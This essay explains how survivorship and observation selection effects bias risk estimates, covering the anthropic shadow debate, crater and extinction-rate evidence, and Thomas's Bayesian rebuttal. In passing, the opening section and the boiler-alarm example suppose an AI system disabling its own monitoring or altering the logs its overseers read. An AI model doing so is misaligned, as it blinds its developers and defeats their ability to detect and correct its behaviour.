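# Learning from outcomes that may destroy the evaluation process itself

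## Feedback that stops when the worst happens

People learn about most risks from the harm those risks do. Insurers count house fires, hospitals count deaths in surgery, and engineers examine wrecked aircraft to find what broke. Some outcomes would end that kind of learning because they would destroy the people or institutions that do the counting. For example, a war that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, and an AI system that disabled its own monitoring would set off no alarm for its developer. Anyone who still receives feedback therefore has a record that excludes the worst case. Statisticians, philosophers, forecasters and machine learning researchers have studied what people can learn from such a record.

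An early example is Trinity, the first test of a nuclear weapon, on July 16, 1945. The physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the explosion would set off runaway fusion in the air. Hans Bethe recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Enrico Fermi mocked the worry shortly before the detonation by taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. If it had, nobody would have survived to collect on the bet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), counts the test as the first man-made risk to humanity's existence. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, but it had some probability given what was known at the time, and Bostrom argues that decisions must rest on the knowledge available when they are made.

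The episode raises three questions, about belief, method and incentives, that people often treat as one. The first is how much the intact sky should have added to the physicists' confidence. The second is whether a laboratory that tests each new weapon and revises its safety estimates from the results could ever correct an estimate of ignition that was too low, when the only result that could expose the mistake would also destroy the laboratory. The third is how incentives affect what bets reveal. Fermi's bettors could win only by betting against ignition, whatever chance they gave it, so their bets would have been a poor guide to their opinions. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a physicist might reason well from the intact sky even if the laboratory's policy could never correct an underestimate of the chance of ignition.

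Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for risks of this kind, since "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." That is true of the fatal error itself, but there are other sources of knowledge. The case against atmospheric ignition, for example, rested on a calculation that burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could spread.

### Terms

An *evaluation process* is whatever observes outcomes and turns them into feedback. It may be a single scientist, a website that scores forecasts, the staff and software an AI developer uses to oversee its models, or humanity as a whole. A *terminal outcome* is one after which the evaluation process no longer exists or no longer works. A *clean record* is a history in which nobody has observed a terminal outcome.

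Whether an outcome is terminal depends on the process in question. A death in surgery ends the patient's own observations, but the hospital can still record it in its statistics. Bostrom uses "terminal" for outcomes that annihilate the people they affect or cripple them irreversibly, and calls the rest "endurable". By that standard the bankruptcy of a forecasting website is endurable, though it is terminal for any forecasts the site has not yet scored.

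### Selection effects and Bayes' rule

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because the content of data affects whether it reaches us. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If small fish slip through the net, the catch is not strong evidence that the pond has no small fish.

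*Survivorship bias* is the selection effect of drawing data only from those who survived a danger. The *Primer* quotes Francis Bacon's 1620 version, in which a man sees a temple painting of people who made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. He asks where the painter has put those who drowned after their vows.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, makes the error in such cases exact. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence actually obtained. In the odds form of the rule, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, one multiplies the odds held beforehand by the ratio of the likelihoods:

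posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × (likelihood of A ÷ likelihood of B)

Arbital illustrates this with a murder. A detective thinks Miss Scarlet is twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the killer, so the odds of Plum to Scarlet are 1 : 2. The weapon is a lead pipe. If Plum were the killer, he would use a pipe about 60% of the time. Suppose Scarlet would use one 6% of the time. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of 10 : 1 gives 10 : 2, or five to one that Plum did it.

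The same rule applies to two hypotheses about the pond, that all its fish are long and that half of them are. If the net takes fish at random, a catch of a hundred long fish has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and (1/2)^100, less than one in 10^30, under the second. If short fish escape through the mesh, every catch consists of long fish under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

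The general remedy is to include the selection process in the likelihood, which means asking how probable it was, under each hypothesis, that this evidence would arrive by this route. This is easy when the selection comes from a fishing net that lets small fish escape, but it becomes contentious when the evidence can be observed only if the person asking has survived.

### Who is left afterwards

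*Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) is a question posted by a user of the forecasting website Metaculus. Around October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters together gave extinction a 1% chance. Metaculus is due to settle the question on January 2, 2100, but three different situations could prevent a true verdict, and each calls for its own kind of reasoning. Everyone may be dead, people may be alive but Metaculus gone, or the site may still be running but controlled by someone who posts whatever result pays best.

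**When the evaluator is gone but people remain,** the problem is missing data. Stock markets are a well-studied case. The long, continuous price records that investors consult come mainly from the United States and Britain. The *Primer* points out that wars, revolutions and currency collapses have wiped out whole exchanges elsewhere, ending their price records. Investment Officer, a trade publication, reports that the 2026 UBS yearbook of investment returns lists total losses in Russia in 1917 and 2022, and in China in 1949.

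People outside a ruined market can still reconstruct its history. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collects price indexes for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. American shares returned 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, the highest of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, one dollar grows to about $23.50 at the American rate and about $1.80 at the median rate. Part of that gap comes from markets that kept trading but did badly, rather than from lost records. But an investor who looked only at the longest unbroken record would have mistaken the best result in the sample for a normal one.

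Sometimes the missing data can be estimated quite closely. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald wrote a series of memoranda on damage to aircraft, and analysts later used his method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. In the popular story, Wald tells the generals to put armor where the returning bombers have no holes. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found little evidence for the story's dramatic details, though W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of Wald's research group, recalled that the military had wanted to protect the parts with the most hits.

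In Casselman's example, 400 planes go out and 380 come back. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. None of these 102 hits was fatal, so someone who read the record naively would conclude that enemy fire is harmless.

Wald assumed that the missing planes had all fallen to enemy fire. A further simplification is that a plane has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit. Now imagine that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, so that every plane came home with its full number of holes. A plane due to take two hits has a chance q² of returning from real fire. The 5% of planes that did return with two hits must therefore stand for a larger share, 5% divided by q², that would have shown two hits under dummy fire. The same goes for every other number of hits, and together these shares must make up the 20% of planes that did not return unscathed:

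0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. At that rate, about 12 of the 20 lost planes went down at their first hit and about 5 at their second.

Wald could not have done this from the returning planes alone. He also needed to know that 400 had set out, and he could know this because the airfield survived the loss of its bombers. If people survive the loss of an evaluator, they can look for a similar record. For example, if Metaculus went bankrupt, anyone with a copy of the forecasts could still score them.

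**The feedback continues but is no longer true.** The record then has no gap to alert anyone. Suppose a plant manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a boiler has a dangerous fault, or odds of 1:4. The alarm would go off in 90% of boilers with the fault and never in one without it. It stays silent. The probability of silence is 0.1 with the fault and 1 without it, so the odds fall to 1:40 and the chance of a fault to about 2.4%.

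Now suppose that the same fault would also cut the alarm's wire. The alarm is then certain to be silent whether or not there is a fault, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a fault is still 20%. A manager who does not know about the wire will still lower the estimate to 2.4%, and will probably grow more confident with every quiet day. More readings from the same alarm do not help, so the manager has to test the alarm itself or find a second instrument that the fault cannot affect. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a model could alter the logs that its overseers read.

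When an outcome would leave no observers, the available data are biased, because somebody must exist to have them. Bostrom calls such biases *observation selection effects*. Bacon's drowned sailors are not an example, because people on shore could have noticed that the sailors were missing, and ordinary statistics can handle their absence.

The standard illustration is the origin of intelligent life. The fact that it arose on Earth doesn't show that it arises on most Earth-like planets, because anyone who asks the question will find that it arose on their own planet, however rare it is. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* imagines a telepathic poll of every intelligent species in the cosmos. Each would report that intelligent life had evolved on its planet, but without a count of the species or of the planets, we couldn't use their unanimous answer to estimate how common intelligent life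 is.

Bostrom adds that the evidence fails to distinguish between the two hypotheses only if intelligent life would have arisen somewhere under both. If a theory implies that it probably would have arisen nowhere, our existence is evidence against that theory. The *Primer* also records a disagreement over what the evidence is. Several philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Roger White, hold that the fact to explain is that life arose on *this* planet, which is more probable if life is common. Bostrom takes it to be that life arose on *our* planet, whichever that might have been, which is certain as long as observers exist somewhere.

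The disagreement also applies to catastrophes. A survivor can describe the evidence as "this world survived" or as "the world I find myself in survived", and the two descriptions may have different likelihoods. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) examines asteroid impacts and concludes that survivors tend to underestimate the risk. A missing stock exchange or a severed alarm wire doesn't raise this problem, because the investor and the plant manager would have been there to reason about the evidence either way.

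### A thousand worlds

Suppose there are 1,000 worlds, so far apart that nobody in one can learn what happens in another. Each world faces some risk of a terminal outcome, which would kill every observer in it. The risk is 1% a year in 500 of the worlds and 20% a year in the other 500. These risks stay constant, and each year's outcome is independent of earlier years. There are no warning signs or narrow escapes from which the inhabitants could work out which kind of world they live in.

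A world with a 1% yearly risk lasts ten years with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904. With a 20% yearly risk the probability is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. Multiplying each by 500 gives the expected number of worlds left, here rounded to whole worlds:

| Years elapsed | Worlds with 1% yearly risk | Worlds with 20% yearly risk | All surviving worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 495 | 400 | 895 |
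| 5 | 475 | 164 | 639 |
| 10 | 452 | 54 | 506 |

After ten years, 494 worlds are gone, 446 of them from the more dangerous half. The 506 that remain all have the same record of ten years without a terminal outcome. A historian in one of them can't tell from the archive whether that world ran a 20% risk every year and was lucky or was never in much danger.

Suppose the historian knows how the 1,000 worlds started out, but not which kind this one is. The evidence is the archive and the fact that someone is alive to read it. What can the historian infer about the risk in year eleven?

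## The argument that survivors underestimate the risk

One answer is that the historian can infer very little, because the archive looks the same in both kinds of world. The astronomer Milan Ćirković put a version of this argument into a formula in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended it in *Anthropic Shadow* and gave it its usual name. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could have survived to observe. They claim that people who estimate risks from history therefore underestimate them.

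Ćirković originally argued against the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life is rare partly because Earth's catastrophes were severe enough to clear room for new species but never severe enough to wipe out complex life. Ćirković replied that intelligent observers on any planet would find a similar history in their planet's past, however rare such histories are.

### One eruption

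The model covers one stretch of past time, say a million years, and one potentially fatal event. Ćirković's example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. The eruption happens with probability P, and if it happens humans survive with probability Q. There are then two ways for people to be alive today. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and they survived it, which has probability PQ. Given that people are here, Bayes' rule makes the chance that an eruption lies in their past

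PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

This is never larger than P. Ćirković divides P by it to get an "overconfidence parameter", which comes to

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

Suppose the probability of an eruption is P = 0.5 and the probability that humans survive it is Q = 0.1. The probability that survivors have an eruption in their past is then 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1/11, and the overconfidence factor is 5.5.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of the Earth. An eruption occurs on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited Earths, 50 of which have an eruption in their geological record. If the inhabitants don't know P and estimate it from their own records, those on 500 planets count no eruptions and those on the other 50 count one. Their estimates average 1/11, but the true value is 1/2. This is what Ćirković and colleagues mean when they say that the real probability is 5.5 times the estimate.

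The error grows as the event becomes deadlier. With P still at 0.5:

| Chance of surviving the event (Q) | Chance that it lies in our past | Overconfidence factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1/11 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1/101 | 50.5 |
| 0 | 0 | no finite value |

Survivors underestimate the risk of rare events by a larger factor than the risk of common ones. If Q stays at 0.1 and P falls from 50% to 1%, the factor rises from 5.5 to 9.9, close to its upper limit of 1/Q, or 10.

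A longer record does not cure the problem. The 2010 paper divides history into N stretches, each with its own chance of an event. In the notation used here, the probability that people survive all N stretches with k events on record is

[N! ÷ (k! (N − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(N − k) × Q^k

With the same values as before, each stretch in a survivor's record has only a 1/11 chance of containing an eruption. After four stretches, survivors have an average of 0.36 eruptions on record, although P implies an average of two. Only about 9% of planets survive all four stretches.

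The same expression supports the main objection, because it is largest when P equals k/N, the historical frequency, whatever the value of Q. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, similarly argues that survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and that this evidence cancels the bias.

### Looking for the shadow in craters

Ćirković and colleagues distinguish the actual distribution of events from the distribution found in the geological record. For asteroids, this is the difference between the population of bodies whose orbits cross Earth's and the set of known craters. Erosion erases some craters, and they argue that estimates must correct for the anthropic shadow as well as for erosion. They expect the shadow to be strongest for large, recent events. A huge impact two billion years ago would have left time for life to recover and for observers to evolve, but the same impact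 a million years ago would not have.

The argument applies only to hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, and whose frequency is uncertain and estimated mostly from records on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares all meet these conditions to some degree. Stellar explosions meet them less fully than supervolcanoes do, because astronomers can also count stellar explosions in other galaxies.

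As a possible illustration, the 2010 paper plots the size of known impact craters against their age. The plot shows no large, recent craters. According to the paper, nobody could ever find traces of a 100-kilometer asteroid that had struck within the last million years, so we can't infer anything from the lack of such traces about how often asteroids of that size hit.

But an empty corner is weak evidence of a shadow, since large impacts would seldom fall within any short period. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *[Link]: Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, one contributor replotted the crater data and saw only a "faint sign" of the effect, based mainly on the three biggest craters. Another noticed that the logarithmic time axis in some of the new plots would produce a downward slope even if impacts of every size happened at random times.

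If the shadow had removed many large recent impacts, the recorded rate of large craters should fall toward the present. *Bayesian time series analysis of terrestrial impact cratering* (Bailer-Jones, 2011) compared several models of the cratering rate over time. For craters wider than 35 kilometers and younger than 400 million years, a constant rate explained the data best. When craters as small as 5 kilometers wide were included, the recorded rate rose toward the present over the past 250 million years, as expected if erosion had worn away older craters.

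The Moon offers a better test, because the same population of asteroids hits it and a large impact there would not have stopped humans from evolving. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues thought this test was impractical, because nobody could date enough lunar craters precisely and most of the large ones came from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago.

In *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019) found a way to date younger lunar craters. A large impact throws up boulders that stay warm through the lunar night and crumble over about a billion years, so a crater surrounded by many warm rocks must be young. They used temperature readings from an orbiting spacecraft to date 111 lunar craters at least 10 kilometers wide, and compared them with 38 craters on Earth at least 20 kilometers wide. The sizes and ages followed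 similar patterns on both bodies. The impact rate rose by a factor of about 2.6, most probably around 290 million years ago. Scientific American's *Lunar Craters Show Spike in Earth-Pummeling Space Rocks* cautions that dating craters from orbit is imperfect, but so is the alternative, dating glass from the small part of the Moon that astronauts sampled.

Mazrouei and colleagues disagree with Bailer-Jones about whether the impact rate has changed, but neither study found a shortage of large recent craters on Earth. That counts against a strong anthropic shadow at these sizes. It is much weaker evidence about asteroids big enough to end human life, because 38 craters are too few to learn much about an event that might happen once in a billion years.

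Evidence from other star systems could point in the other direction. Ćirković's 2007 paper cites observations of the nearby star Tau Ceti, which is about twice as old as the Sun but may have ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it. If many systems are like that, Earth has had an unusually quiet history. For asteroids, though, the anthropic shadow has little practical importance, because astronomers can search for dangerous bodies directly. The 2010 paper acknowledges that these searches now matter more than crater counts for estimating the hazard.

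### Events that nobody could survive

In the extreme case where Q is zero, survivors' records contain no events, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

Their main example is vacuum decay. Physicists have speculated that empty space might not be in its most stable state. If so, a bubble of the more stable state could form and expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Some people feared that particle accelerators might trigger this. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions more energetic than any accelerator could produce, and both had survived. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this is not reassuring, because nobody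 would be around to consider the argument if the collisions had been fatal. They find the same mistake in a 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva.

They accept, however, that other evidence can fill the gap. For example, knowledge of the surrounding stars can show that a passing black hole is unlikely to destroy Earth, even though Earth's history alone can't. For vacuum decay, they endorse a method that Bostrom helped devise five years earlier.

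### What Earth's late birth implies

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) begin with the same worry. They write that we can't rule out, from our survival alone, that vacuum decay sterilizes a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because our planet might just have been extraordinarily lucky. They then look for evidence that such luck would not explain.

For some catastrophes, we can look for evidence beyond the Earth. One fear was that an accelerator could create a tiny black hole, or a particle called a strangelet that converts ordinary matter into more of its own kind. If natural particle collisions often produced either one, some planets and stars would have collapsed. But the other planets in the solar system have survived for 4.6 billion years, and some visible stars are more than 10 billion years old. Their survival is free of the selection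 effect, unless their collapse would also have destroyed the Earth.

This test cannot detect vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and the sight of a distant star's destruction would arrive at the same moment as the destruction itself. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore use the date Earth formed. Every observer must live on a planet that has survived, but that planet need not have formed late. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to produce late planets with observers on them, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

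To make this exact, they assume that catastrophes strike at a constant average rate of one every τ years. A region then escapes for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is a billion years, for example, the chance of escaping falls by 63% with each additional billion years. They take the rate at which habitable planets formed at each time t, f(t), from earlier simulations of the buildup of heavy elements and of dangers such as exploding stars. The probability that an observer's planet formed at time t is then proportional to

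f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

Observers also need time to evolve after their planet forms. Nobody knows how long that usually takes, but the length of the wait doesn't affect the relative probabilities of different formation dates. The chance of surviving the periods before and after formation is the product of the chances of surviving each, so the wait multiplies the probability of every date by the same factor.

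Tegmark and Bostrom then calculate what fraction of observers would find themselves on a planet as young as Earth for each value of τ. The fraction is 5% if τ is 2.5 billion years, 1% if it is 1.6 billion, and 0.1% if it is 1.1 billion. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike less often than about once in a billion years. A Brookhaven National Laboratory report had estimated that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Combined with Tegmark and Bostrom's limit, that estimate would put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

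The bound may be conservative. The physicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out that the volume of space from which a bubble could have reached us grows steeply with time, so late planets would be even rarer under frequent vacuum decay than the formula implies. But the method depends on simulations of planet formation and on treating Earth as a random draw from all planets with observers, an assumption that philosophers dispute. It also covers only natural catastrophes that permanently sterilize a planet, which excludes nuclear war and engineered diseases.

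### How long humans have lasted

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the length of the record itself, which seems at first to invite exactly the error that Ćirković described. They begin by ignoring the problem. If natural causes bring a constant extinction rate of μ a year, the probability that humans last t years is

e^(−μt)

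The likelihood of an annual extinction rate μ is the probability that humans would have survived this long at that rate. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about one chance in a million of surviving for 200,000 years, roughly the age of some modern human fossils found in Ethiopia. Earlier starting points give tighter bounds on the rate. The table shows the annual risks at which the chance of survival falls to one in ten and to one in a million.

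| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk at a likelihood of 1 in 10 | Annual risk at a likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

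Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then ask how much the selection effect could weaken these bounds. Humans could not study their own survival until they reached "observerhood", the point at which they had developed language, writing, science or whatever else the task requires. The team recalculates the likelihood given that humans reached this point before going extinct, under several models of how long it takes.

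In the simplest model, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate of θ a year. The corrected likelihood is

e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))]

When observerhood arises quickly, θ is large, the bracket is close to 1 and there is almost no bias. When it arises very slowly, the bracket approaches 1 + μt. This raises the likelihood of high extinction rates only modestly, because e^(−μt) shrinks much faster. Even if observerhood took billions of years on average, the bound of 1 in 87,000 would loosen only to about 1 in 50,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

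A high extinction rate selects for speed as well as luck. Suppose that humans typically died out within 1,000 years but would take a million years on average to become observers if they survived. The rare survivors would mostly be those who happened to become observers early, after about 1,000 years. Their history would be short, whereas ours is 200,000 years long.

This reasoning fails if observerhood cannot come early. In the most extreme model, observerhood takes a fixed time, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − fixed time)). If that time were 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of survival would be evidence about the extinction rate. A rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would then have a likelihood of about 0.6, compared with two in a billion if the whole record counted. Models in which observerhood requires many successive steps, or grows steadily more likely over time, approach this extreme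 when they make early observerhood nearly impossible.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such certainty implausible. They put the chance of our existing at one in 200 million if the extinction rate is 1 in 10,000 and the wait is fixed at 200,000 years, though the model's own formula gives about one in 485 million. They argue that anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also allow some chance that science could have developed unusually fast. They also note that modern behavior such as making art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of it in Africa go back 164,000 years. This shows that some groups developed much earlier than others, though it doesn't show that any could have developed science within 10,000 years.

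They also compare their bounds with records that depend less on human survival. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Other human-like species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Both figures imply a yearly risk well below the cautious limit of 1 in 14,000. Eruptions larger than 1,000 cubic kilometers may occur every 17,000 years, a rate close to that limit, but few of them would threaten the species. Even Toba may have been less dangerous than Ćirković's example suggests, since people in South Africa thrived before and after it and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

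The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they provide no reassurance about nuclear weapons, for example. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. On those odds, if one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the cautious limit for all natural causes combined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also note that the bias does not depend on consciousness. A machine would need the same correction if the danger it was estimating affected whether it could make estimates.

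### Hidden fragility

Alexey Turchin, writing with two anonymous coauthors on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues define observers too broadly. He counts only people who could understand the anthropic shadow, who have existed for about 50 years. But the late arrival of such people does little by itself to weaken the bounds. To overturn them, he would have to show that it was almost impossible for such people to appear early.

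Turchin's larger concern is that natural hazards may have left the Earth in a state that people could easily upset. He imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core with a 50% chance of exploding every 100 million years and sterilizing the surface. The chance of surviving 4.5 billion years is then one half to the 45th power, or about 1 in 35 trillion. Any survivors would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million years, so the natural risk is hardly urgent. But if the reactor were always close to exploding, a human probe sent into the core might set it off. He compares such a world to an overinflated balloon, which may hold for some time if nobody touches it.

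He calls this condition "anthropic fragility". It requires some quantity, like the pressure in the balloon, that triggers a catastrophe when it passes a threshold. Human activity must also be increasing that quantity, and people must overestimate the safe limit because every world that crossed it has lost its observers.

Turchin applies the idea to global warming. In some simulations, ocean-covered planets shift abruptly to a "moist greenhouse", with average temperatures near 60°C. Turchin argues that Earth's history makes the margin before such a shift look wider than it may be. Earth has been about 15°C warmer in the past without shifting, but if it had shifted, no one would be here to observe it. He suggests dividing the apparent margin by about ten, which would put the threshold between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming.

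The factor of ten comes from assuming that survival was very unlikely. Something that had only one chance in 1,000 of lasting as long as it has must have gone through about ten half-lives, so its next half-life is a tenth of its present age. Turchin applies the same fraction to temperature. A commenter on the essay asked why Earth's chance of surviving past warm periods should have been so small. If it had been 50%, the same kind of calculation would give a margin of about 26°C.

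The commenter also found that the planet in a key simulation had started out about 6°C warmer than the Earth is now. Turchin then recalculated the threshold as 9°C or 10°C above preindustrial temperatures. His point about the geological record still has some merit, because past warm periods are less reassuring if a fatal one would have left nobody to study it. But locating the threshold requires climate physics, and in a different version of the same model, Earth's climate stayed stable with carbon dioxide at 16 times its preindustrial level. Turchin warns that researchers calibrate climate models partly on Earth's past, so the selection effect may partly affect the models too.

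## The reply that the two effects cancel

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. On standard Bayesian accounts, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. Part of our evidence is that no catastrophe has ended life on Earth, which is more probable if such catastrophes are rare.

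He accepts that survivors tend to have fewer potentially fatal events on record than the true rate implies. But he argues that the evidence from survival offsets this, so the observed frequency is still a good estimate. In his view, Ćirković and colleagues focused on the shortage of recorded events and neglected the evidence from survival.

### How the cancellation works

The algebra starts from the formula that Ćirković and colleagues derived for the probability that life survives n periods with exactly k eruptions on record:

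[n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last factor, Q^k, is the chance of surviving k eruptions. It depends on the number of eruptions and how deadly they tend to be, but not on P, so it cancels in any comparison of two values of P against the same record. The first factor cancels for the same reason. The remaining factors give the likelihood for a coin that landed heads k times in n flips. This likelihood is largest when P equals k/n, and it falls more steeply away from that value when the record is longer.

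Take 110 periods with 10 eruptions, none of them fatal. The likelihood of P = 1/11 divided by the likelihood of P = 1/2 is

[(1/11)^10 × (10/11)^100] ÷ (1/2)^110 ≈ 4 × 10^18

This ratio is the same whether Q is 0.9 or 0.01. Even someone who initially thought P = 1/2 was a billion times more probable than P = 1/11 would end up thinking it was billions of times less probable.

The two opposing effects are both inside this result. The probability of getting through one period alive is 1 − P + PQ, so the probability of getting through all n is that number to the power n. Given survival, each period contains an eruption with probability PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ), which is the formula behind the overconfidence factor. The probability of any particular sequence with k eruptions, given survival, is then

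P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k ÷ (1 − P + PQ)^n

Multiplying this by the probability of survival removes the divisor and leaves the coin-flip likelihood times Q^k. The table splits the evidence from the 110 periods this way. Each entry gives the odds by which that evidence favors P = 1/11 over P = 1/2.

| Chance of surviving an eruption (Q) | Survival alone | Ten eruptions, given survival | Both together |
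|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 4 × 10^18 : 1 | 4 × 10^18 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10^11 : 1 | 1 × 10^7 : 1 | 4 × 10^18 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10^24 : 1 | 1 : 840,000 | 4 × 10^18 : 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10^28 : 1 | 1 : 4 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^18 : 1 |

When Q is 0.1, a geologist who took survival for granted would favor P = 1/2 over P = 1/11 by 840,000 to one. But a planet is about 3 × 10^24 times more likely to survive 110 periods if P is 1/11, which far outweighs the first ratio. Deadlier eruptions make both effects larger but don't change their product.

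An example in the 2010 paper has the same property. Ćirković and colleagues start with every value of the frequency and deadliness of disasters equally likely, then plot what someone should believe after two disasters in four periods, neither of them lethal. The function they plot is largest where the chance of a disaster is 1/2, the observed frequency.

### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković and colleagues started from known values, P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and predicted the record that survivors would have, whereas a geologist has the record and wants to know the rate.

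Thomas points out that the two questions can have different answers. A survivor who learned that P was 1/2 should expect to find eruptions in about one period out of 11, since histories with few eruptions are easier to survive. But a survivor who counts eruptions in one period out of 11 should conclude that P is about 1/11. If P were 1/2, only about three planets in 10^29 would last 110 periods, so a survivor with this record is far more likely to be on one of the safer planets.

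He then shows how someone could arrive at the figure of 5.5 from the geologist's side. Among survivors, the value of P that makes an observed frequency f most probable is

f ÷ (Q + (1 − Q)f)

With f = 1/11 and Q = 0.1, this comes to 1/2. For someone who knows that no eruption was fatal but has not yet counted the eruptions, the count is strong evidence for a rate near 1/2. But even before counting, this person should have thought that P was probably close to zero, because 110 periods had passed without a fatal eruption.

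Suppose a geologist begins by treating every value of P from 0 to 1 as equally likely, for an average of 50%. Learning that life survived all 110 periods cuts the average to about 1%. Counting ten eruptions then raises it to 9.8%, close to the observed 9.1%. If the geologist counts the eruptions first, the average goes to 9.8%, and learning that life survived all ten does not change it.

Thomas calls the mistake *base-rate neglect*, judging a hypothesis by the latest evidence while ignoring how probable it was beforehand. He gives the example of a medical test that comes out negative for fewer than 1% of people who have the disease. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but it doesn't make everyone who gets one 99% likely to be healthy. If a patient had a 99.9% chance of being ill before the test, and the test comes out negative for 1% of ill people and all healthy people, the patient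 is still about 91% likely to be ill after a negative result. In the volcano example, the long survival supplies the base rate.

He finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues are claiming, partly because they compare the "actual probability" of an event with "our initial estimate" without saying how anyone would have made that estimate. If they meant only that survivors' records contain fewer events than P implies, their arithmetic is correct, but it would be wrong to tell a survivor to multiply the observed frequency by 5.5.

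### From a volcano to a coin

In the algebra, a survivor is like someone counting coin flips. A skeptic could reply that coin flips don't kill the person counting them. Thomas connects the two situations through a chain of four imaginary cases, and each step from the volcano to the coin removes one unusual feature.

In *Supervolcano*, one person is born in each generation until life ends. Before each birth, an eruption occurs with chance P, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack, the nth person, knows Q and consults the geological record to estimate P. If any earlier eruption had been fatal, he would not exist.

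*The Martians* removes the danger to the person making the estimate. Jill belongs to the nth generation on Mars, where nobody risks extinction, and she learns everything about Earth's eruptions. She could have discovered that one of them had ended life on Earth, which Jack could never have done. If Jack and Jill pool their knowledge, both know Earth's history and that they both exist. The only important difference left is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill.

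Thomas says that learning "I am Jack" would tell Jack nothing about P. Whatever P is, the shared evidence leaves two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, and Thomas considers them equally likely. He also rejects the idea that Jack could know without investigation that no eruption had been fatal. Like Jill, Jack infers this from the fact that Earth has an nth inhabitant, and before he learned where he lived, he could have been the Martian for all he knew.

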